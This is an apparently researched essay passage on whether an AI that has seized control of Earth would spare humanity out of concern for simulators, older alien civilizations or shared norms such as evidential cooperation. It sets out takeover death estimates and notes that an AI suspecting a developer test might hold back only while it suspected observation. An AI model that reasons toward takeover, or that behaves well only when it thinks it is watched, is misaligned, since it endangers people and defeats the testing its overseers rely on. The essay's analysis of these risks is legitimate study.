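Dai concludes that the argument loses much of its force without a commitment. The size of the loss depends on how much the doubt lowers *p*. If the doubt halved *p* in the earlier example, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the expected gain would fall from 9 to 4 billionths, and the AI would still do better to spare humans.

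### How much this adds to the chance of survival

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates about an 85 per cent chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or be competing with other AIs that would overtake it. It might also never get round to something it cared about so little, as often happens with trivial priorities in human organizations. This leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

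After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that want to kill humans and 5 for deaths in the takeover, for a total of around 25 per cent. He expects about half of all people to die on average, since many could be killed without humanity going extinct. He sets aside the possibility that our world might be a simulation.

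The 85 per cent includes both the AI's own concern for humans and trade with aliens, simulators and distant civilizations. Greenblatt doesn't give separate figures for these, so his estimate doesn't show how much the outside powers contribute. If, for illustration, the AI's own preferences had a 70 per cent chance of providing the motive and outside powers had an independent 50 per cent chance, together they would give 85 per cent. Without the outside powers, the chance of a sufficient motive would then fall from 68 to 56 per cent. A different split could make them matter far more or far less.

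A reader of the notes thinks there is no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would have even a small motive to spare humans. The reader gives only 1 per cent to the AI's own preferences, because an AI trained well enough to care about people properly probably wouldn't have taken over. Compensation from surviving humans in other branches gets another 1 per cent, and trade with aliens gets 5 to 10. On those figures humans would probably die, and most of their chance of survival would come from trade with aliens.

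## Whether older civilizations or simulators exist

The chance of a reward for sparing humans, *p*, can't be higher than the chance that an older power exists, because aliens must exist to save anyone and a simulator can reward an AI only if the AI's world is a simulation. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because one could exist in several ways. These possible hosts differ greatly in what they could do to an AI on Earth.

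| Possible host | Could it act on Earth? | How it could influence a new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Yes, unless its purposes require it to leave events alone | By shutting the AI down or rewarding it |
| Civilization within physical reach | Only after contact | By trade, war or exclusion |
| Civilization too far away ever to make contact | No | Only if each side acts on predictions about the other |
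| Civilization in another universe | No | Only if each side acts on predictions about the other |
| God | Yes | By any means, including after death |

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's case for simulators in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* begins with computing power. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A convincing simulation of human history would have to reproduce the brains of about 100 billion people for 50 years each, but it would need to fill in the details of the physical world only where somebody looked. Bostrom puts the total at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Multiplying his inputs gives about ten times that, but the computer would still need only a tiny fraction of a second.

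Suppose a fraction *f* of civilizations at our stage go on to run simulations of histories like their own, and each of these runs *N* of them on average. For every real history there are then *fN* simulated ones. If simulated and real histories contain equal numbers of people, the share of people who live in simulations is

*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilization in a thousand runs a million simulations, *fN* is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. If only one in a billion does so, *fN* is 0.001 and the share is about 0.1 per cent. Because *N* could be enormous, the share is close to 1 unless *f* is extremely small. *f* could be that small if almost every civilization dies out or stalls before it can run such simulations, or if almost none of the rest choose to run them. Bostrom concludes that either one of these is true or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

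Bostrom argues that if we knew what share of people live in simulations, each person's confidence that they live in one should equal that share. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 90 per cent of people carry it, someone who has never been tested should be 90 per cent confident that they do. He adds that if most people lived in simulations and everyone bet that they did, most would win.

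The simulation argument doesn't establish which of its three possibilities is true. In 2003, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly between them, which gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (Tierney, 2007) quotes him as putting it at 20 per cent, which he called no more than a gut feeling. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but avoids a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has.

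The simulation argument assumes that a computer running the right program could be conscious, which an AI would find easier to accept than many humans do. People who reject this premise can be sure they aren't in a simulation, because they know they are conscious. An AI can't rule out a simulation this way, because it is already a program, and a copy of it on a simulator's computer would go through the same reasoning.

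### Evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom's estimates of computing power rely on the physics we observe. If our world is a simulation, the physics outside it may be different. He replies that if we are in a simulation, the outer world must allow simulations, since it contains one, and if we aren't, our physics is real and the estimates stand. Either way, one of his three possibilities holds. The reply successfully defends that conclusion, but it doesn't make a simulation any more likely, because the estimates are reliable only if we assume we aren't in one.

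Another objection is that an AI may know too much about itself to doubt whether it is in a simulation. Suppose it expects its successors to simulate its takeover many times, but to have lost small details such as the temperature of one server at noon. If the AI remembers a reading of 41 degrees, and none of the simulations will include that reading, it seems to know that it is the original.

This reasoning is unreliable, because a simulated AI with a different reading could use it and be wrong. It is better to start with what the AI should have believed before it saw the reading. Suppose it knew only that there would be one real takeover and nine simulated ones, each with a different temperature. A reading of 41 degrees is no more likely in the real takeover than in a simulated one, so after seeing it the AI should still put its chance of being real at 10 per cent.

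The objection does not defeat this version, but this version relies on judgments about how likely different worlds are before the AI has any evidence. Those judgments are easy when real and simulated takeovers differ only in a server's temperature, but much harder when the simulations might contain different species or laws of physics. There is no agreed method for making them.

Hypotheses that involve very large numbers of simulated AIs create another problem. Suppose the AI finds strong evidence that nobody in its universe has the resources to run simulations. It can still imagine an outer world with a trillion simulated AIs that all find the same evidence. Unless it considers that outer world more than a trillion times less likely than the ordinary one, it will conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and almost no discovery could then persuade it otherwise. This resembles Pascal's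 mugging, with a huge number of minds in place of a huge reward, and an AI could reasonably refuse to reason this way.

Even without these problems, the argument rules out only believing both that most minds like one's own are simulated and that one's own isn't. An AI can avoid this by doubting that there are many simulations. If it gives a 30 per cent chance to a world where simulated AIs vastly outnumber real ones, and 70 per cent to a world with no simulations, its chance of being in a simulation is about 30 per cent, not 99.9 per cent. The main uncertainty is therefore what advanced civilizations do with their computers, and we have almost no evidence about that.

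### An AI at the moment of takeover

Some minds may have more reason than others to suspect that they are in a simulation. In his FAQ, Bostrom considers someone as prominent as Elon Musk, who might wonder why he, out of billions of people, is in such an unusual position. Simulators may be more interested in exceptional people and may run partial simulations that model only a few of them in full detail. Bostrom calls this reasoning "murky", but it would apply even more to an AI that was taking over a planet.

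Suppose there is one full simulation for every ten real histories, so *fN* is 0.1. An ordinary person's chance of being in a simulation is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If simulations that include the takeover are a hundred times as common as full ones, *fN* for the AI is 10, and its chance of being in a simulation is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The extra simulations would hardly change an ordinary person's odds of being simulated, because each contains so few minds. Bostrom calculates in the 2003 paper that most simulated people would live in single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion of these for every simulation of a full history. But for the AI at the centre of a takeover, a simulation of only that event counts as much as one of all human history.

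Somebody would still need a reason to simulate takeovers. Nelson and Matolcsi want to deter AIs in worlds where alignment fails. An older civilization might want to know how new superintelligences behave before it meets any. The AI's own developers might also be testing it in an artificial environment. An AI that suspected this could hold back for a while, even if it thought no older power existed.

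The AI's own plans could provide further evidence about whether simulators exist. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, says that if we started running simulations of people like ourselves, we would have very strong evidence that we were in one, because we would know that civilizations reach that stage and run them. An AI that intended to simulate other young AIs, perhaps to predict how they would treat it, would have similar evidence before it ran any simulations. If it had no use for such simulations, it would have some reason to think that other AIs don't run them either.

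Bostrom suggests that simulators stop a simulation once its subjects use too much computing power. If so, simulated takeovers may also be far more common than simulations of what happens afterwards. An AI that was about to turn a planet into computers would be close to that point. If it was still running long after doing so, it would have good reason to think its world was real.

The AI might be unwise to look for more direct evidence. Physicists have proposed checking whether high-energy cosmic rays show signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a crude simulation. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method, and thinks they could fake the results. He also cites Preston Greene's argument that a successful test could lead the simulators to shut the simulation down, because its history would no longer resemble a real one. Philosophical arguments don't carry this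 risk, since people in real worlds think of them too. An AI that agreed with Greene might choose to remain uncertain.

Bostrom thinks simulation doesn't have very radical implications for how people should live now, and recommends that they brush their teeth, sleep enough and be kind. But he finds it plausible that such considerations will influence a superintelligence's choices.

### Civilizations within physical reach

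The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate how many civilizations share our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins, and how long civilizations remain detectable. With a hundred billion or more stars in the galaxy, even modest values for these factors imply many civilizations. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that expectation and the lack of any sign of them.

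*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox arises from multiplying single best guesses and ignoring how uncertain each one is. In its toy example, a star produces a civilization only if nine things happen, each with a probability between 0 and 0.2. If every probability is set to its average of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contained none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each probability is drawn at random from the whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

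To apply this to real estimates, Sandberg and colleagues collected published values for the factors in the Drake equation, picked one value for each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median result was 100 detectable civilizations in our galaxy and the mean was 53 million. Even so, 30 per cent of the results implied that we are probably alone in the galaxy, and 10 per cent that we are probably alone in the observable universe. The confidence interval for the 10 per cent figure runs from 0.2 to 20 per cent.

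Sandberg and colleagues think the published values understate the uncertainty, mainly about how life begins. Astronomers know the rate of star formation to within about a factor of ten. But the chance that life begins on a suitable planet depends on how often lifeless chemistry produces something that can evolve, how much suitable material there is, and how long the process has to occur. Sandberg and colleagues let that chance range over 200 orders of magnitude. Life on Earth is only weak evidence that the chance is high, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has life. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that there is a substantial probability that no other intelligent life exists in the observable universe.

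We see no signs of other civilizations, which is further evidence against older ones. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that spreading across the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. A civilization with a modest head start could therefore have settled the galaxy before humans evolved. The paper suggests that none has because exponential growth can't be sustained. If so, older civilizations may exist but have stayed small.

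Sandberg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that require almost every civilization to behave alike. If a thousand civilizations had arisen in our galaxy and 99 per cent had stayed at home, ten would still have spread. Even if such an explanation were true, it would do little to help the humans in the running case, because a civilization that never leaves home is unlikely to meet the AI. Bostrom's idea assumes that other civilizations want to expand, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists this among the assumptions that need better support.

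The lack of visible civilizations is weaker evidence about distant galaxies. We see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, and a civilization could have spread through it since. But some of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for any probe launched today to reach, so even if the observable universe contains another civilization, the AI may never be able to meet it. Bostrom thinks it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains anyone else. A superintelligence that understood the origin of life could revise that probability sharply in either direction.

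### Infinite space and other universes

The case for older civilizations is much stronger if space is infinite. Bostrom says space would be infinite if the universe is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself. Such a universe contains infinitely many civilizations, including very advanced ones, however rarely they arise. A finite but immense universe would probably contain many too.

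Most other civilizations could be extremely far away. The observable universe contains the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁰ galaxies like ours, by the threshold that Sandberg and colleagues use. If a civilization arises in only one such galaxy in 10³⁰, we would expect one civilization in every 10²⁰ regions the size of the observable universe. The nearest would typically be millions of times farther away than anything we can see, too far for any signal from Earth ever to reach it.

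Some theories of cosmic inflation also predict a vast or infinite number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow universes with many different physical laws. If these theories are right, older powers almost certainly exist somewhere, but they are no better able to act on Earth than civilizations in distant parts of our own universe.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that advanced civilizations exist in other branches of reality, but those branches may have so little weight that they should hardly count in a decision. Bostrom thinks the interpretation may therefore leave the expected amount of cosmic host unchanged, although it could still raise the probability that we are in a simulation.

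In his example, a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises and runs 1,000 simulations of our history. If only one outcome of the toss happens, the chance that we are in a simulation is about 50 per cent. If both outcomes happen in separate branches of equal weight, the simulation formula with *f* equal to one half gives 500/501, or 99.8 per cent. The same would be true of an ordinary universe with many civilizations, half of which ran simulations. A large universe can therefore make it more likely that a power with direct control over Earth exists, even if its distant civilizations can never reach us.

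An infinite universe complicates this calculation because it may contain infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, and the ratio between two infinities is undefined. Bostrom proposes counting both groups inside a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, if there is one, and finding the value that the simulated share approaches as the sphere grows. He points out that cosmologists need a method like this anyway. In an infinite universe somebody makes every possible observation, so a theory can be tested only if some observations are more typical than others.

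### Whether existing is evidence of a crowded universe

Bostrom also mentions the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Suppose the physical evidence leaves two theories equally likely. In the first, the universe contains one civilization like ours, and in the second it contains 100 of the same size. Under SIA, the second theory becomes 100 times as likely as the first, so its probability is about 99 per cent.

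Under the main rival principle, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Somebody like you exists under both theories, so your existence doesn't favour either, and each stays at 50 per cent.

SIA can override almost any physical evidence. If the second theory implied a trillion civilizations instead of 100, SIA would favour it by a trillion to one. An experiment that favoured the smaller universe by a million to one would still leave the larger one a million times as likely. Many people take this as a reason to reject the principle, although its defenders can reply that a universe with more people like you had more chances to produce you.

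An AI that accepted the self-indication assumption (SIA) would think intelligent life is much more common than the physical evidence alone suggests, but it wouldn't necessarily expect civilizations nearby. SIA favours theories with many observers who see what we see, and we see no sign of other civilizations, so it doesn't especially support a galaxy full of visible ones. It fits better with a very large universe whose civilizations are far apart, or with a vast number of simulations. Nobody knows which anthropic principle a misaligned AI would use.

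### Existence and the power to act here

It is much easier to believe that older powers exist than that any of them could reward or punish an AI on Earth. The best-supported ones are distant civilizations in an infinite universe, which can never act here. Simulators could act here, but the case for them depends on what advanced civilizations choose to do, which is unknown.

A God could also act in our world, but Bostrom doesn't argue that one exists. He says the simulation hypothesis neither implies nor rules out an all-powerful God, since simulators would be natural beings bound by the laws of their own world. Still, a lifelong atheist told him that the simulation argument was the best argument for God he had ever heard, and immediately became an agnostic. An AI would have to judge whether God exists mainly on the arguments people already use.

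How much the difference in reach matters depends on the AI's decision theory. Suppose an AI gives a 20 per cent chance to being in a simulation and an independent 5 per cent chance to one day meeting a stronger civilization. Setting God aside, the chance that at least one power could act on it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24 per cent. This is the figure that matters to a causal reasoner, but for an evidential reasoner, the civilizations of an infinite universe might bring the chance that some relevant power exists close to 100 per cent.

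Even the lower figure, a 24 per cent chance that the relevant powers exist, could give an AI a reason to spare humans. In the earlier example, *p*, the chance of a reward for sparing them, had to exceed *q*, the chance of a reward for doing the opposite, by more than 0.1 percentage points. With a 24 per cent chance that the powers exist, the gap between the two chances, assuming they do exist, must be more than about 0.4 percentage points. An AI could therefore think that it was probably alone and still have a reason to spare humans, as long as it had some idea of what an older power would want.

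## Whether they would share norms that a new AI could know

An AI that believes in older powers still has to work out what they want. Otherwise the chance of a reward for sparing humans (*p*) and the chance of a reward for doing the opposite (*q*) will be almost equal and cancel out. Shared norms could give the AI a reason to favor one over the other, because it would have to discover one set of rules instead of the separate wishes of countless civilizations.

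### A ladder of assumptions

A March 2026 essay on the cosmic host breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration and are conditional on older civilizations existing.

| Rung | Assumption | Chance if the lower rungs hold | Chance that every rung so far holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Some form of rationality describes how aliens and superintelligences think | 90% | 90% |
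| Coordination | At least some of them can coordinate on a large scale | 60% | 54% |
| Preferences | They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole | 70% | 38% |
| Normativity | Some of those preferences give a newcomer a moral or prudential reason to comply | 80% | 30% |
| Discoverability | A superintelligence can find out what those preferences are | 50% | 15% |

Each assumption is at least 50 per cent likely, but the chance that all five hold is only 15 per cent. If each were 90 per cent likely, the chance would be 59 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent likely, it would be 3 per cent. Treating the assumptions as independent can exaggerate the doubt, because the truth of one can make others more likely. For example, civilizations that can coordinate over vast distances probably reason in predictable ways, which would make their norms easier to discover.

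Even a 15 per cent chance that the ladder holds could be enough. In the earlier example, *p* had to exceed *q* by more than 0.1 percentage points. If *p* and *q* differed only because of shared norms, *p* would have to exceed *q* by more than about 0.7 percentage points in the cases where the ladder holds. If the ladder fails, some motives would remain, since a lone simulator can reward or punish an AI without sharing norms with anyone. But the AI would have no general way to predict what an unknown power wanted.

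### Three ways norms could form

Norms could develop through contact, much as human ones do. Civilizations of similar strength would meet repeatedly, see how the others behaved, and settle on rules for shared problems. Distance makes this difficult. Civilizations 100,000 light years apart would need 200,000 years to exchange a question and an answer, so a dispute could be over before either side had responded to the other's first move. If one side is much stronger, it can impose its own rule, but that rule would be a command rather than a norm.

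Each side may also be unable to check the other's conduct except where their territories meet. An AI would decide the fate of humans far from any such border, so a norm based on contact might not cover that decision. But an AI that had spared humans could bring some of them to the border as proof.

A civilization might also try to influence regions it doesn't control. On Earth, great powers have often found it easier to influence other countries than to govern them. Negotiation across interstellar distances is so slow that a civilization would probably fix a policy in advance, such as refusing to trade with anyone who had destroyed a weaker species. If many civilizations fixed similar policies, newcomers would in effect face a norm. Norms wouldn't arise this way if civilizations don't care what happens elsewhere, can't make credible commitments, or find conquest easier than influence. Credible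 commitments are especially difficult because a civilization that threatens to punish someone a million years from now may gain nothing by carrying out the threat when the time comes.

Correlated reasoning requires no messages. Each civilization would model the others and choose the policy it expected them to choose. Critch's boundary norms, which he supports with Payor's lemma, would arise this way. The March 2026 essay calls it the most speculative of the three routes, because civilizations with different decision theories or background assumptions might model each other badly, leaving their choices almost uncorrelated. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the most detailed attempt to specify how much correlation is enough.

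### Cooperation between agents who reason alike

ECL began with Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which introduces the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose C or D. Choosing C adds $2 to every other player's winnings, while choosing D adds $5 to the player's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. But each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C and only $5 if everyone chooses D. The players know that they think alike about such problems, so a player who chooses C has evidence that the others will too.

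Let *d* be the amount by which choosing C rather than D raises the probability that each of the other players chooses C. An evidential decision theorist expects choosing C to bring an extra 19 × $2 × *d*, or $38*d*, from the other players, and to cost $5.

| *d* | Expected gain from the other players | Gain after giving up $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact copies) | $38.00 | $33.00 |
| 50% | $19.00 | $14.00 |
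| 20% | $7.60 | $2.60 |
| 10% | $3.80 | −$1.20 |
| 0% (no correlation) | $0.00 | −$5.00 |

C is the better choice only if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 per cent. Oesterheld accepts that people on Earth are seldom correlated strongly enough for this reasoning to matter between them. But in a large universe the threshold is far lower, and with a million other players it is only 0.00025 per cent. Even if 99.99 per cent of all agents ignored such reasoning, a billion others might remain. If an agent's cooperation made each of these one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it could expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

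The agents don't have to be able to repay each other. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, consider three agents who reason alike and are arranged in a ring, where each can help only the next. Each can think of its choice as "give" or "keep", and its giving is evidence that the agent behind it will give too. An AI that followed ECL would therefore help any agent that reasoned this way, whenever it could do more for that agent's goal than for its own with the same resources. Oesterheld argues that, ideally, all these agents would pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, which makes ECL more like a general norm than a series of trades.

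Oesterheld also explains why an agent can't use this reasoning to make everyone serve it. Suppose a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He adopts it because he is Dennis, so his choice isn't evidence that anyone else will. At most, it suggests that a player called Dana will make an exception for Dana. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would gain nothing by deciding that the universal norm is to make paperclips.

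Having a large number of agents doesn't by itself make cooperation worthwhile, because an agent's choice is also evidence about others who share its goal. Nguyen and Aldred imagine a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your goal. Each can take $1 for its own goal or have $3 divided equally among the goals of all million agents. Given your choice, each agent who shares your goal is 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others is 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar is then worth about $21 to your goal, and sharing is worth about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other goals.

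If your influence over the agents with other goals fell to 0.05 points, sharing would be worth only about $15, and taking the dollar would be better. But if both kinds of influence halved, sharing would still be better, at about $15 compared with $11 for taking the dollar. In this model, sharing is better only if your influence over agents with other goals is at least about a third as strong as your influence over those who share yours. Nguyen and Aldred take no joint position on what ratio is realistic, but Nguyen thinks it is high enough to favour cooperation.

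The ratio could be low for an AI whose closest matches elsewhere came from similar training and had the same goal. For example, if a paperclip maximizer's choices were correlated only with those of other paperclip maximizers, they would all make paperclips anyway. Oesterheld doubts that correlation is limited to near-copies, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory.

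Oesterheld points out that multiplying a tiny influence by a vast population differs from Pascal's mugging. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, a small influence on each of many agents can make it very likely that some of them cooperate. This is a good answer to doubts about individual agents, but not to doubts about whether an agent should treat such correlations as a reason to act at all, because if that is wrong, it is wrong for every agent, however many there are.

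Learning more about other civilizations can also weaken an AI's reason to cooperate with them. In a variant of Oesterheld's game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will choose D. The player then does better to choose D, and would do better to choose D even if told that everyone else would choose C. An evidential AI that moves second in a prisoner's dilemma is in the same position. Similarly, an AI that learned exactly how other civilizations behave would lose its evidential reason to follow their norms. So unless it was updateless, it would have to know what the norms were without knowing too well who followed them.

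Supporters of ECL are unsure how much it should change anyone's priorities. *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (Finnveden 2023) tentatively estimates that ECL makes these interventions 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, and that including distant misaligned AIs among the partners adds little. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* explains that this estimate depends heavily on an intuition that people would care a little about alien values even without ECL. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't care about them, so the estimate doesn't apply to it. In 2024, Nguyen and Aldred knew of no public critiques of ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* notes that ECL is not currently one of the center's research priorities.

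### Convergence and its critics

Civilizations would find it easier to agree on norms if they became more alike as they advanced. Bostrom suggests several ways this could happen. Sufficiently enlightened individuals may come to want the same things. Societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves may be drawn towards the same values. He doesn't regard human disagreement so far as strong evidence against this, because technology is about to change the conditions people live in. Nearly all alignment failures might also produce AIs with the same unintended goal.

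These forms of convergence could lead to very different norms. Enlightened individuals might agree on compassion, while misaligned AIs might agree on a goal their makers would have hated. An AI that was confident the others had converged would still have to work out which norms they had converged on.

Partial convergence might be enough for shared norms. Nguyen and Aldred quote a thought experiment by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which only two kinds of society spread between galaxies. One cares most about individual happiness and the other about meaningful relationships. With so few possibilities, each could guess what the other wanted, and both would be better off if each spent a tenth of its time on the other's values. Bostrom adds that even enemies may favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

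Many civilizations might have no interest in such norms. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the writer Stanisław Lem considered civilizations that expand at first and later merge into their surroundings. Others might hide because they expect to be attacked. The futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilizations retreat into smaller and denser structures, and avoid sending messages because these would make younger civilizations too similar. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggest that civilizations might lie dormant for billions of years, until the universe is cold enough for them to compute more efficiently.

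An AI that saw no sign of other civilizations couldn't tell which of these explanations was right, and each implies something different about what older civilizations want. Civilizations in hiding might want a newcomer to keep quiet. Dormant ones might want it to leave their resources alone, the ones Smart describes might want it not to contact younger civilizations, and indifferent ones would want nothing from it.

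If some civilizations stay quiet, the others could still share norms. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that, even if a society agreed not to expand, a splinter group could leave once travel required few enough resources. Some civilizations would therefore probably spread. The norms would then come from the civilizations that most wanted influence. These might be a small and unusual minority, so an AI could infer little about them from what advanced civilizations are usually like.

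Alien minds might also be too different from ours, or from an AI's, for their reasoning to be correlated. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend to produce human-like intelligence. Dolphins and octopuses are intelligent without needing technology such as radio telescopes. A simple rule of thumb can also work better than elaborate reasoning in the environment where the rule evolved, but fail elsewhere. A species could therefore be well adapted to its own world without reasoning as we do or having any concept of a moral norm.

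Differences in reasoning are less of a problem with civilizations that could reward or punish a superintelligence. Such a civilization has probably mastered enough mathematics and physics to build computers or spacecraft, so its reasoning must overlap with the AI's to some extent. But the overlap may not include the reasoning that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on, since human experts who agree about physics still disagree about whether to cooperate with a perfect copy of themselves.

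Rational agents may not even share the intermediate aims that AI researchers often expect of them, such as gathering resources. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that not every goal gives an agent reason to do this, at least on the main accounts of what promoting a goal means. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weaker tendencies. His agents tended to reduce variation they couldn't control, keep future choices open, and make their own desires less likely to change.

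### Five candidate norms

The March 2026 essay proposes a "Minimal Large World Set" of five norms and claims that any rational agent would have instrumental reasons to adopt them under uncertainty in a large universe. If so, an AI could derive them without knowing about particular civilizations. The table shows whether that claim holds for an agent that cares only about its own goal.

| Norm | What it requires | Would a self-interested agent adopt it? |
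|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Keep accurate beliefs and avoid self-deception | Usually, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal |
| Impartiality | Give some moral weight to every being that can be wronged or harmed | Not without some further reason |
| Priority for suffering | Put preventing extreme suffering ahead of adding mild pleasure | Not without some further reason |
| Large-world cooperation | Compromise with agents whose choices are linked to its own, in proportion to the link | Only if it has a suitable decision theory and the link is strong enough |
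| Caution | Prefer reversible choices and avoid permanently fixing the outcome | Sometimes |

ECL provides only part of a case for impartiality. It gives an agent reason to consider the goals of others who reason in the same way, but an animal that feels pain doesn't reason that way. Its suffering would count only if some of the cooperating agents cared about animals. The essay acknowledges that giving priority to suffering is contested, and allows those who reject this priority to leave it out. Since human philosophers treat this norm as optional, an AI could hardly assume that distant civilizations had all reached it.

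Gallow's results give mixed support to a norm of caution. An agent that wants to keep its future choices open has reason to avoid irreversible acts. But an agent that wants to stop its desires from changing has reason to fix its values permanently, which is one of the outcomes the norm is meant to prevent. An AI racing a rival may also decide that waiting is too risky.

The essay's claim is modest because it covers only agents that are already reflective, cooperative and concerned about the universe as a whole. It is not surprising that cooperative agents would adopt a norm of cooperation. According to the essay, fewer norms would apply to everyone if the members of the host have very different minds and societies. Norms of accurate belief and conditional cooperation are the most likely to be shared despite these differences, but they don't specify which other beings an agent has to consider.

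### What an AI could learn by thought alone

A superintelligence could study these questions much more systematically than anyone has. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, coined the term "metacosmology" for this hypothetical field. It would cover which simple physical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what goals the minds there tend to have, and what resources their civilizations control. A superintelligence could use the answers to estimate the probabilities of different kinds of simulator that might be running our world.

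An AI could answer some of these questions by computation alone. It could prove which policies are stable among agents that understand each other. With enough computing power, it could also simulate the evolution of life under many different conditions. Suppose 700 of 1,000 simulated civilizations came to reward newcomers that spared weaker species. The AI would then have a first estimate of 70 per cent, but the figure would depend on which conditions it chose to simulate. It would need observations to find out how common those conditions are, and no telescope could show it other universes or, if it is in a simulation, what lies outside.

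Less ambitious guesses are possible too. Oesterheld suggests looking at how biological and cultural evolution shape values. On this basis, Nguyen and Aldred expect agents that practise ECL to want more resources and to care more about happiness and suffering than about matters specific to Earth, such as the traditional family. They think such guesses are less reliable for misaligned AIs, whose goals could vary much more widely.

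Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be dangerous, because the better an AI understood its possible simulators, the more they could influence it. Some might try to blackmail it. She suggests that anyone who studies metacosmology should first commit to not giving in to such threats.

A misaligned AI can also treat its own existence as evidence about the older powers. A paperclip maximizer that has taken over Earth knows of one civilization that lost control to an AI with no concern for its makers. If this is what usually happens, many of the older powers may be misaligned AIs too. The AI could then start by asking what it would reward in their position.

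## Whether such norms would protect humans

If the older powers share norms, and the AI in control of Earth works them out and follows them, the fate of humans depends on what those norms require. A minimal norm might require only that humanity survive. A more generous one might give humans enough resources to live well, and the most generous would let them govern themselves.

### Survival, resources and self-government

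An AI could preserve humanity without keeping any current humans alive. A contributor to the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a stingy superintelligence could store only genetic data and internet archives. Once humans were no longer inconvenient, it could create new ones and start them off in a society of AIs that posed as people.

A norm that required an AI to keep humans alive might not require it to keep many of them alive. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* addresses a future AI and gives it reasons to preserve humanity. In a reply, a critic accepts some of these reasons but notes that an AI could act on them with far fewer people than exist now. A commenter on the same appeal worries that such arguments replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because they may not encourage the AI to give people lives worth living.

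Keeping humans comfortable would take few extra resources. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a likely outcome is that humans live well on resources that are small by a superintelligence's standards, but never regain power. Even slight concern for human welfare might produce this outcome.

Letting humans govern themselves is a bigger concession than sparing them, because free people might build a rival AI. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that they do, and that the rival would take half of everything the first AI could have had. The first AI's expected loss is then half a millionth of that total, or 500 times the billionth it gives up by sparing humans. It could avoid most of this loss by banning AI research, but humans would then govern themselves only within limits it set.

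### Agreements among powers that were once weak

In *The Hour I First Believed*, an April Fools' Day essay presented as speculation, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that powerful AIs might agree to protect the weak because each could have been weak itself. He builds partly on the idea of a "values handshake" between two AIs. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other thumbtacks, and both predict that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Each gets as much as it could have expected from a war, without the destruction. But a party with no chance of winning would get nothing from such a handshake, and humans would be in that position after a takeover.

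Alexander then considers a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A being whose predictions are always right tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $5. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $5, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Alexander suggests that strong AIs might regard their strength as a lucky toss. They would then give weaker AIs more influence than those AIs were strong enough to win, because they would have wanted the same if they had turned out weak.

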